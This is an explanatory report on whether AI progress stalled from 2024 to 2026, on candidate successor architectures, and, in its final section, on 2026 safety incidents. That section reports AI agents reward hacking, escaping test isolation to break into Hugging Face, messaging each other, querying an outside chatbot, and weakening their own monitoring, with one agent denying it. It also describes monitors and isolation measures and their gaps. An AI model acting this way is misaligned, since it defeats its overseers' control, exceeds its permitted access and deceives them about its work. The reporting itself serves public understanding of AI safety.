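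In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, then called Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left it that year, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The investor Marc Andreessen said that the leading models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities".

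Other people drew different conclusions from the same reports. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "there is no wall". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called scaling laws empirical observations that might not hold forever, and thought the next gains would come from giving models more time to reason. By February 2025 Marcus had concluded that pure scaling had failed. He doubted that reasoning would rescue the industry, because developers were demonstrating it mainly in mathematics and code, where they can generate huge amounts of training data and check the answers.

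OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, two months before these reports. In December 2024 it announced o3 and said that the model could solve about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult new math problems on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI, which created the test, later measured about 10% for the version of o3 that OpenAI released. That was well below the announced score, but still a large gain in a year when models had supposedly stopped improving. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, which disappointed many people.

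OpenAI's series now supports the reports about pretraining. thezvi reads it as showing that the base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the change of tokeniser may hide part of the improvement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, also worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Even if the plateau is real, OpenAI may have been able to build a better base model. If Epoch AI is right that the company chose a smaller model for GPT-5, that decision explains part of the plateau.

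But progress had not stopped. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* reports that on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, judges preferred GPT-5.2's output to a professional's 70.9% of the time, up from 38.8% for an earlier model. The grading is noisy, according to the post, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis separately rated GPT-5.2 only slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that both models were only incremental improvements, but that they had crossed "an invisible capability line" and could now solve much harder coding problems.

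Pretraining then started improving again. The series falls from GPT-5.3 onwards and is much lower by GPT-6.2. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to research done by AI. If pretraining had reached a hard limit in 2024, this fall should not have happened. OpenAI chose the test and reported the scores itself, so the evidence would be stronger if outsiders could repeat the measurement.

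The turn to reasoning is better described as an addition than as a change of paradigm, although the flat years are a fairly good argument for the second description. For most of three years, a stage of training that hardly existed when GPT-4 came out seems to have produced most of OpenAI's improvement. But Pachocki says the stage grew out of GPT-4, whose ability to use a chain of thought led OpenAI to train that ability directly. If reasoning had replaced the older approach, pretraining would probably also have become a minor expense that nobody was trying to improve, and the results of 2026 show otherwise.

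This episode also suggests that a stall may not make developers give up their approach. When one layer of it stopped producing gains, for whatever reason, they put more effort into another. They did not need to abandon the transformer or admit a mistake, and their earlier investments stayed useful.

### The sceptics' forecasts and the records of 2026

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people in the field, about two-thirds of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. The question did not ask whether progress was about to end, though people often quote the survey as if 76% of AI researchers had said so. The sample was small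 for the field and leaned towards people who do not train the largest models. They may have less to gain from optimism, but they also see less of the unpublished evidence.

Sutskever made a related claim in late 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and Transformer quotes him as saying that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Sutskever has an interest in this view, because his own laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, has to compete with much larger companies on ideas. But OpenAI's explanation of its 2026 results fits the view reasonably well, since the company credits research as well as computing power.

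Models quickly broke several benchmark records after these statements. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The best models scored in the low single digits when the test came out in March 2025, and Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in small games without instructions, so it has to discover the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with different surrounding software, which included features OpenAI had designed to manage what information stays available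 to the model. The gap shows that a test measures the surrounding software as well as the model, so the lower score is the one to compare with other models.

QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% for Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the test between those dates after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores come from slightly different sets of problems. The faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but they can hardly explain a rise of more than 90 percentage points.

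These results refute the claim, made in late 2024, that models had reached a ceiling. They are weaker evidence against the AAAI respondents' view, because a system can master puzzles and mathematics and still be bad at much of what people do. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" in the early 2025 survey included the reasoning training behind much of the later progress. Respondents who answered "unlikely" with larger pretraining runs in mind may have been right.

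Tests also stop being informative once models can do nearly everything in them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on the model's ability, and Understanding AI warned that an apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Conversely, scores that level off near 100% look like a plateau even if the models are improving as fast as ever.

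### Altman's bet on another architecture

In March 2026, Altman bet that somebody would find an architecture far better than the transformer. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, saw this as a retreat from Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. He also cited Elon Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right" and Meta's delay of a model as signs that insiders were losing faith in scaling.

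Altman's words do not quite support that reading. In the passage Marcus quotes, Altman was describing where he would look for a "mega breakthrough" in research, with AI's help. He did not say that transformers had stopped improving or that OpenAI needed a replacement to reach AGI. The remarks about xAI and Meta are even weaker evidence, because a company can be badly organised or late with a model for many reasons unrelated to the model's architecture.

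OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was much more definite a month later. He told Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI". In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was putting more resources into its existing approach. It had just closed its video-generation product, partly because it lacked the computing power for everything, and was concentrating on its core language models. Altman and Brockman could both be right, since an approach may be good enough to reach AGI and still be much worse than one that nobody has found.

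### What would count against each claim

"Progress has stopped" is the easiest of the three claims to test, and it is false for 2026. The claim fails if a new model clearly beats its predecessors on problems that none of them trained on, with the same surrounding software and a similar budget for each answer. It also fails if the error of new base models keeps falling on the same text with the same tokeniser. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to meeting the first condition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These are internal estimates, and the success rate varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of software.

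It is still unclear whether the approach can reach human-level generality, and researchers disagree about what would prevent it. In September 2026 three researchers discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described models that excel at every task people turn into a test or a training exercise but fail at other tasks. He thought this outcome unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some skills that carry over to new tasks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that each new model amazes people but starts to feel dumb after about a month, because its weakest abilities hold up the work. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten wondered how far transformers with reinforcement learning are from the best learner that could run on a chip.

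Patel himself suspects that most of the progress has come from more and better data, and that models have hardly improved at learning from a given amount. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person has heard or read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because it leaves out what people learn from sight, touch and practice, and what they inherit through evolution. But if he is broadly right, developers can keep improving their models only in fields where they can obtain or generate enormous numbers of examples.

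Another version of this argument concerns mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a major result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Ruthenis argues in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that models seem to lack an ability, because they have produced a result this large by combining existing ideas before producing even one small new concept. But mathematicians may disagree about what counts as a new concept, and a sceptic could raise the standard after each result. The argument would be easier to test if a panel of mathematicians agreed on the standard in advance and then judged results without knowing who or what had produced them.

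In a fair test of generality, outsiders would choose unfamiliar jobs in several fields after the model's training had ended. They would give the model and a capable person the same instructions and a similar amount of practice. If a transformer-based system did about as well as the person in nearly all of the jobs, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the approach cannot reach human-level generality. Current benchmarks cover only small parts of such a test.

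The claim that something better exists is almost impossible to refute, because the failure of one alternative does not rule out the next. It becomes less plausible each time a well-funded rival design loses to transformers with equal computing power and data, especially if the gap widens as both get larger. To be testable, the claim needs a date and a threshold, as in the wager between Frankle and Rush. For example, one could predict that by the end of 2028 a language model without attention will match the best transformer available then, on tests run by outsiders, with a tenth of the training computation.

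## Checking whether there is a replacement to move to

Intel had the Pentium M before it dropped NetBurst, and certificate authorities had SHA-2 before they gave up SHA-1. A developer that wanted to abandon large language models would also need a replacement. Researchers have proposed several candidates, and most would keep more of the current approach than their supporters imply in speeches.

### Predicting representations instead of tokens

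Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022. He wants AI systems to have a world model, which he says lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (AsiaOne, *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, 2026).

Next-token prediction suits text better than video, because much of a filmed scene is unpredictable. A model that predicts every pixel uses capacity on the exact position of each blade of grass. A JEPA model first turns the video into a representation, a set of numbers that summarises it, and then predicts the representation of whatever is missing. The representation can leave out the grass and keep the path of a moving ball.

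Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and adjusted the model to reduce

error = |P(E(x)) − E′(y)|

where x is the clip with parts hidden, y is the whole clip, E is an encoder that produces the representation, and P is a predictor that fills in the hidden parts. The obvious danger is that E could give every clip the same representation, which would make the error zero and the model useless. To prevent this, the team used a second encoder, E′, for the target. E′ is a slowly changing average of earlier versions of E, and the training never adjusts it directly to make the prediction easier.

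Both the encoder and the predictor are transformers, so switching to JEPA would replace next-token prediction but keep the transformer, large-scale pretraining and the data centres. Developers could also no longer measure progress by log-perplexity, because a JEPA model doesn't assign probabilities to possible next tokens. By Dosi's standard, that makes JEPA a better candidate for a new paradigm than its familiar parts suggest.

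### What V-JEPA 2 could do with a robot arm

To control a robot, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. The predictor estimates how an action will change the representation of the scene. The researchers gave the system a photograph of the goal. It tried 800 possible movements inside the model, kept those whose predicted results were closest to the goal, and sampled new ones near them. After ten rounds, the arm made the best movement, and the system observed the scene again and repeated the process.

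The team tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. Octo, the comparison system, learned by imitating recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

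The lead over Octo is large, but the individual success rates are imprecise. With 20 attempts, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 92%. Placing a cup succeeded more often than grasping one, which is odd because placing requires grasping first. This may be due to chance, or to the two extra photographs of intermediate steps that the researchers supplied for the placing tasks.

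They also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. Cosmos also failed every attempt to pick up and place an object. This supports LeCun's argument against predicting pixels, but it isn't evidence against language models, because Cosmos is not a language model.

Researchers helped V-JEPA 2 by manually trying camera positions until one worked well, and its predictions became less accurate further into the future. It also predicts a single future instead of several possible ones. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, mentions a version that can represent several, but researchers had studied it only in theory and toy experiments.

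Much of the published progress in 2026 was in speed and simplicity. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains the encoder and predictor together from raw pixels, whereas its closest predecessor needed a training objective with seven terms. *UniJEPA* (2026) reports that LeWorldModel had a planning success rate of 68.9%, slightly below V-JEPA 2's 71.2%, but planned six times faster. UniJEPA's own model reached 75.8%, in a comparison its developers chose. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, found that predicting representations worked better than predicting raw inputs when observations were unpredictable or planning was hard, as LeCun would expect. Planning is still slow, and *WARP-JEPA* (November 2026) is devoted to reducing the computation it requires.

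### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025. Quartz reported that the company was by then building "superintelligence" from language models under Alexandr Wang, an approach LeCun had come to doubt. He founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI) in Paris and became its executive chairman. In July 2026 he told a conference that language models were a dead end (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

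AMI was seeking about €500 million in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In March 2026 it announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, about €890 million (AMI's *Official launch* (2026)). Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) gives the same amount and a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. The investors include Bezos Expeditions, Samsung, Temasek and Nvidia. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer, so its investment is weak evidence about which approach it expects to win.

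This is a lot of money for research but very little by the standards of the leading developers; Anthropic raised about 80 times as much in its share sale. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has warned that the company is starting with fundamental research and will not have a product or revenue quickly (Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that AMI had no product and about a dozen staff in early June, and that current world models had proved brittle on a new benchmark from LeCun's own circle.

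At the end of October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study claiming that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*). Even if that is right, a better picture of the world may not make the small model better at any job. Outsiders also need to test the result, as they would any claim by the founder of a rival company.

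JEPA would have won in robotics if a robot built on it could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen from a spoken request, and did so more reliably than robots built on language models with similar data and computing power. That might still give OpenAI and Anthropic little reason to change, since their customers mostly pay for text and code. To replace language models, a JEPA system would have to write software or answer legal questions at least as well as they do. V-JEPA 2 answered questions about videos only after Assran and colleagues had connected it to a language model.

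### Learning mainly from experience

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton helped found the field of reinforcement learning. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), they argued that AI has nearly used up what it can learn by imitating people. Good human text is finite, and a system trained on it will struggle to discover things that no human knows. A system that acts and observes the results produces its own data, which improves as the system does.

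They wanted agents to learn over months or years instead of in short, separate conversations. Rewards would come from measurable results rather than a person's opinion of a plan. Someone reading a cake recipe, for example, can only guess whether it is good until they eat the cake. Agents would also be free to reason in ways that do not resemble human language.

Their main recent example was AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more by trying things and having a program check each step. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But AlphaProof is a transformer that DeepMind first pretrained on code and mathematical text, so it is better evidence for adding experience to the current approach than for replacing it. Mathematics is also unusually easy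 to check.

In its pure form, this approach would do away with pretraining on human text, the most expensive layer, but it learns inefficiently. Transformer notes that a Florida teenager needs 50 hours of supervised driving to get a licence, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the teenager has driven 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 130,000 times as much practice. This comparison exaggerates the teenager's efficiency, because the teenager has also spent years watching traffic and drives less well than a commercial system would have to. Still, a system that learns only by trial and error needs either a very good simulator or a setting where it can make a great many mistakes without causing harm.

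Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Press reports in February 2026 said he was raising about $1 billion in a round led by Sequoia Capital. The approach will have won if a system never trained on human text matches the leading language models at a useful job outside games and formal mathematics, using a similar amount of computing.

Safety is a poor reason to switch to the approach Silver and Sutton propose. They acknowledged that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They hoped that such agents could also detect when people were unhappy and adjust their own behaviour, but this depends on the agents responding to the right signals, which developers already struggle to ensure.

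### Jerry Tworek's change of view

Jerry Tworek was one of the strongest believers in reinforcement learning at OpenAI. After GPT-4, he thought large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave with Rohan Anil, describes how he changed his mind. Anil had been one of the leaders of pretraining for Google's Gemini.

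Tworek saw scores rise with each model while reliability in ordinary use lagged behind. He came to think that training tasks and tests are closely linked, because researchers design both around the same list of skills. Users bring vaguer problems, in combinations the list does not include. When a model fails at one of these, researchers collect examples and train the next version on them, because the model does not learn from the failure on its own.

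A model can already pick up new information after release in two ways, but Tworek finds both inadequate. It can use information in the current conversation, but that space is limited and its contents disappear. The developer can also keep adjusting the model's parameters, which takes a lot of data and tends to damage older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Tworek wants to build the ability to learn into the architecture. He still thinks reinforcement learning works, but considers it only one way of learning from experience. A footballer improves by kicking the ball and seeing where it goes, while a student may understand a theorem by thinking about definitions, without any reward.

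Silver and Tworek therefore agree about learning from experience but disagree about how much of it reinforcement learning can handle. Tworek and Anil founded a company, Core Automation, to look for an alternative. They say the next architecture need not discard the transformer, and Anil insists that a design that runs badly on real hardware has no practical value. If they succeed, they would end the separation between training a model and using it, but probably keep much of the rest of the current approach.

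Tworek's statement deserves a little more weight than the usual founder's pitch, because he admitted that his own forecast, which gave a date, was wrong. But in the interview he offers an argument and no test results. A convincing result would be a model that was put to work at an unfamiliar company, improved steadily at the work over six months without its developer retraining it, and kept its old skills.

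### State-space and diffusion language models

State-space models replace attention, or most of it. They keep a running memory h and update it with each new token x:

h(new) = A·h(old) + B·x

The model then computes its output from h. In recent versions, A and B depend on the token, so the model can keep a name and discard a comma.

The memory's fixed size reduces the computation needed for long texts but limits how much detail the memory can hold. If h stores a million bits, the model cannot reliably repeat a passage that contains two million bits of information. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) proved a version of this and found that transformers were much better than fixed-memory models at copying text and looking things up in it, which a model must do when a programmer asks for line 4,000 of a file.

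Developers therefore mix the two. In Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2025, three of every four attention layers use a running memory and the fourth uses full attention. Moonshot reported that this cut the memory needed for stored text by up to 75%, in line with the ratio of layers, and made writing up to six times faster with a million tokens of context. It also said that the hybrid beat full attention when both were trained the same way. MiniMax's return to full attention is a reason to wait for larger tests. Moonshot, Alibaba and Nvidia all build hybrids, which means much of the funding for hybrids comes from companies that also sell or support ordinary transformers.

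Diffusion language models can generate the tokens of a passage in any order. In training, the developer hides a random share of the tokens in a passage and the model learns to predict them. To generate text, the model starts with a fully hidden passage, predicts every token at once, keeps the predictions with the highest probability, and predicts the rest again. Ten or twenty rounds can produce hundreds of tokens, whereas an ordinary model would need one step for each.

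Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion, announced in May 2025, wrote 1,479 tokens a second. In Google's comparison with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its small models, the diffusion model scored about the same on HumanEval, a programming test (89.6% against 90.2%), but far lower on difficult science questions (40.4% against 56.5%). Inception, a start-up that sells diffusion models for programming, raised $50 million that November from investors including Menlo Ventures and the venture arms of Microsoft and Nvidia. Its models, like most diffusion language models, are transformers.

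State-space and diffusion language models still learn from huge collections of text, go through reinforcement learning and run on the same chips as current models. A developer could adopt either one and sell it as a faster version of its existing product. State-space layers would have replaced the current design once they did most of the computation in the leading developers' flagship models, and diffusion would have done so once those models no longer wrote one token after another. Neither change would satisfy someone who thinks that language models are unsafe, because developers would still train agents in the same way, by rewarding them for getting results.

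### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, proposed a replacement for safety reasons. "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" (2025), which he wrote with co-authors, argues that developers should stop trying to build ever more capable agents. Training a system to imitate people or earn rewards may give it goals of its own, such as avoiding being switched off. The paper proposes a system that explains the world and has no goals of its own.

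The design has two parts. The first proposes theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. The second answers questions by averaging over those theories:

P(answer) = sum over theories of P(theory, given the data) × P(answer, if the theory is true)

Suppose people in a village fall ill, and the system assigns a 70% chance to a contaminated well and a 30% chance to flu. Closing the well would have a 90% chance of ending the outbreak if the well is contaminated, and a 10% chance if the cause is flu. The system therefore estimates a 66% chance that closing the well would work (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). It does not close the well, and nothing in its training rewards it for getting the well closed.

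The Scientist AI also has to treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as evidence that it is true. An ordinary language model learns to produce whatever people tend to write, while the Scientist AI would have to account for the possibility that the writer was mistaken or lying.

The most obvious objection is that anyone could turn this system into an agent. A short program could repeatedly query it for the command most likely to make money, run that command and report the result back. The paper accepts that this is possible. As a partial safeguard, it proposes that the system estimate how likely an answer or action is to cause serious harm, and block it if the probability is above a threshold. This protects against a careless user, but not against someone who steals the system or runs a copy without the check, so the paper also calls for laws and other controls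 on who can build agents.

A second objection is that agents will still outcompete systems that only advise. Gwern argued in a 2016 essay that an advisory system is slower because a person has to approve each step, and learns less because it cannot choose its own experiments. Bengio and his co-authors reply that much of what people want from advanced AI is scientific knowledge, which an advisory system could help supply by proposing explanations and experiments. It could also check the actions of other companies' agents and help researchers find out whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent safely.

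That reply is reasonable for medicine and physics, but weak for the market developers serve, where customers pay for agents that finish the job. The checking role is the easiest to sell, but it would leave the agents in place, so a developer that bought it would add a layer to its current approach without abandoning any of it.

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to build the system, started with about $30 million from donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, roughly 3% of what AMI raised. The 2025 paper is a research plan with no large-scale results. The design would succeed as a guardrail if it stopped nearly all harmful actions in tests run by outsiders without blocking much useful work. It would replace agents only if developers stopped selling them, which probably depends more on law than on the quality of the system.

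### How they compare with earlier successors

| Candidate | Earlier successor it most resembles | Why |
|---|---|---|
| State-space hybrids | Deep networks in speech in 2011 | They replace one component and leave the system around it |
| Diffusion language models | Neural networks in speech around 1990 | They work, but do not clearly beat the standard method |
| Joint-embedding world models | LeCun's digit-reading networks of 1989 | They do well at narrow tasks and may need far more data and computing |
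| Learning mainly from experience | DuPont's substitutes for CFCs around 1980 | People know that it works in places, but it is unsuitable for most uses |
| Scientist AI | Mirror molecules made by chemists | It promises most of the benefit without the dangerous part, but chemists could already make their molecules |

The resemblances are loose, and the delays in the middle rows varied a lot. Neural networks took about 20 years to overtake the standard method in speech, and the kind LeCun used in 1989 took 23 years to win at ImageNet. DuPont's substitutes progressed much faster once a treaty had created a market for them. AI researchers now have far more money and computing power than LeCun had in 1989, so 20 years is not a forecast for replacing the current approach.

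None of the candidates is yet on sale and comfortably better at the main job, as the Pentium M was. The hybrids come closest, but a developer that adopts one keeps most of its old approach. A developer worried about a plateau could try several of these ideas at little cost, since most of them run on chips it already owns. A developer worried about the safety of its agents has fewer options, because only Scientist AI directly addresses that problem, and it has the least money and the fewest published results.

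## Judging what developers changed after the safety failures of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic learned that their agents could break into other organisations' computers during tests, and neither company had a safer kind of agent to switch to. Both stopped some of their work, discarded some and changed how they train. On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described the slowed releases and paused training runs, but said that "neither is stopping."

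### Anthropic's faulty training tasks

During reinforcement learning, a model practises in "environments", each with a task, the software the model may use, and a program that scores the result. If the scoring is faulty, the model can get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to repair a program might instead change the test that checks the repair.

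Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an early case. In February, while training Mythos Preview, the company noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a saved copy of the model from before these habits appeared, changed the training environments and resumed training.

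By spring Anthropic's staff were producing environments faster than they could check them. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, which might teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April the company froze all changes to its environments for about a month, rebuilt the software behind them, and made every repaired environment pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use, for problems that ranged from reward hacking to tasks that didn't work. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

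### The July breach and the August pause

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they reached the internet, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed most of the activity to a research model the company had never planned to release.

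OpenAI found that this model's training had reinforced some of the behaviour. During one training run, agents probed hidden files and system settings more and more often, and were rewarded when it worked. The test also contributed. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the breach, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a task if no model had ever solved it.

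OpenAI was not running its monitoring system on this test. The company estimated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. One team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems, after an outside evaluator mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. A few days later the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

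OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. OpenAI also began requiring monitoring whenever a sufficiently capable model used tools in reinforcement learning or testing. It estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

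Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and by the end of August it had restarted most of its reinforcement learning. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers had temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards.

### The incident of 20 September

OpenAI's stronger safeguards failed within weeks. According to the Israeli news site ynet, an agent in training had to identify a person from biographical clues and a piece of their writing. When its search tool gave no answer, the agent found a way to put its questions to a chatbot outside the company, though nobody had asked it to test the security.

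OpenAI's monitoring system worked, but its staff did not stop the agent in time. They received a top-priority alert in less than 12 minutes and one acknowledged it three minutes later, as Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* recounts. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, they should have paused the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Confusion about whether to end the experiment left the agent running for nearly two and a half hours, until someone stopped it manually.

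OpenAI then halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, and decided not to resume training the model involved. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce a safety case before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power companies already write them, though OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make its own as rigorous.

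OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reported that OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after news of the shelving.

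Problems continued after training restarted. Clubic describes two incidents from early October in which OpenAI agents weakened the monitoring of their own work during routine programming jobs. One of the agents denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents had taken ordinary programming instructions as permission.

### The move off the live internet

In October, Anthropic and OpenAI both cut some of their models off from the live internet, which is the closest thing to a joint change of practice in 2026. Anthropic ended live access in all its internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its own models. About two weeks later, on 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had strengthened the isolation of its training and testing and was training its frontier models without live access. The two changes overlap, but Anthropic's concerned testing and OpenAI's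 mainly concerned training. Customers' products can still browse the web.

OpenAI replaced live access with what it calls an offline world, a large indexed collection of saved web pages. Agents can practise searching, browsing and using applications there without accessing real websites. The company intends to keep the restriction until its safeguards are good enough to allow wider access.

The isolation is incomplete because the computers need some outside connections for researchers to run and supervise experiments remotely. OpenAI had its own agents look for weaknesses in these connections, and they found some in almost every service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company fixed these weaknesses and said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors detecting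 them.

The dates do not support the conclusion that OpenAI copied Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that the model of 20 September had found a way out of the offline world. OpenAI must therefore have built the offline world before Anthropic announced its own change in October. The companies announced their changes two weeks apart, but the order in which they made them is less clear.

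There is no public sign of an agreement between them either. Both had suffered similar incidents and were under government pressure. A wire report carried by EdexLive says that Anthropic's disclosures, which included actions against US government websites, prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems. Outside experts had been recommending isolation since the summer, and Alspach (2026) quoted some of them on 30 July in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no products to sell, paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work around the start of October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Several organisations probably adopted similar measures separately because they had the same problem.

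The companies accepted a burden without being sure their rivals would share it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that full isolation would make a company acting alone safe enough to justify the expense, since research teams would practically have to move into the data centres (UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*). OpenAI chose a cheaper version that cuts off only the models and lets researchers stay where they are. This could still hold OpenAI back if agents learn less from saved pages than from real websites, which the Greek technology site Infocom says nobody knows yet.

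This episode shows that competitors can give up a risky practice at about the same time without a treaty. It is weak evidence that they would give up their whole approach, because they can train an agent on saved pages and still release it as a product.

### Unnamed staff and a delay until January

On 24 November Axios reported that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had become more capable and harder to control. According to Exame, Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people who knew about the companies' internal discussions. They said some of the models might never be released to the public. The options under debate included keeping future models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of more advanced ones.

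Exame names none of its two dozen sources, so an outsider can't check whether they work on safety or on products, hold shares, or plan to start a rival company. Any of these would affect how far to trust their warnings. Two dozen sources are better evidence than a single leak, but they may have been describing the same few meetings. Both companies confirmed that they had taken specific safety measures, and neither announced a general halt.

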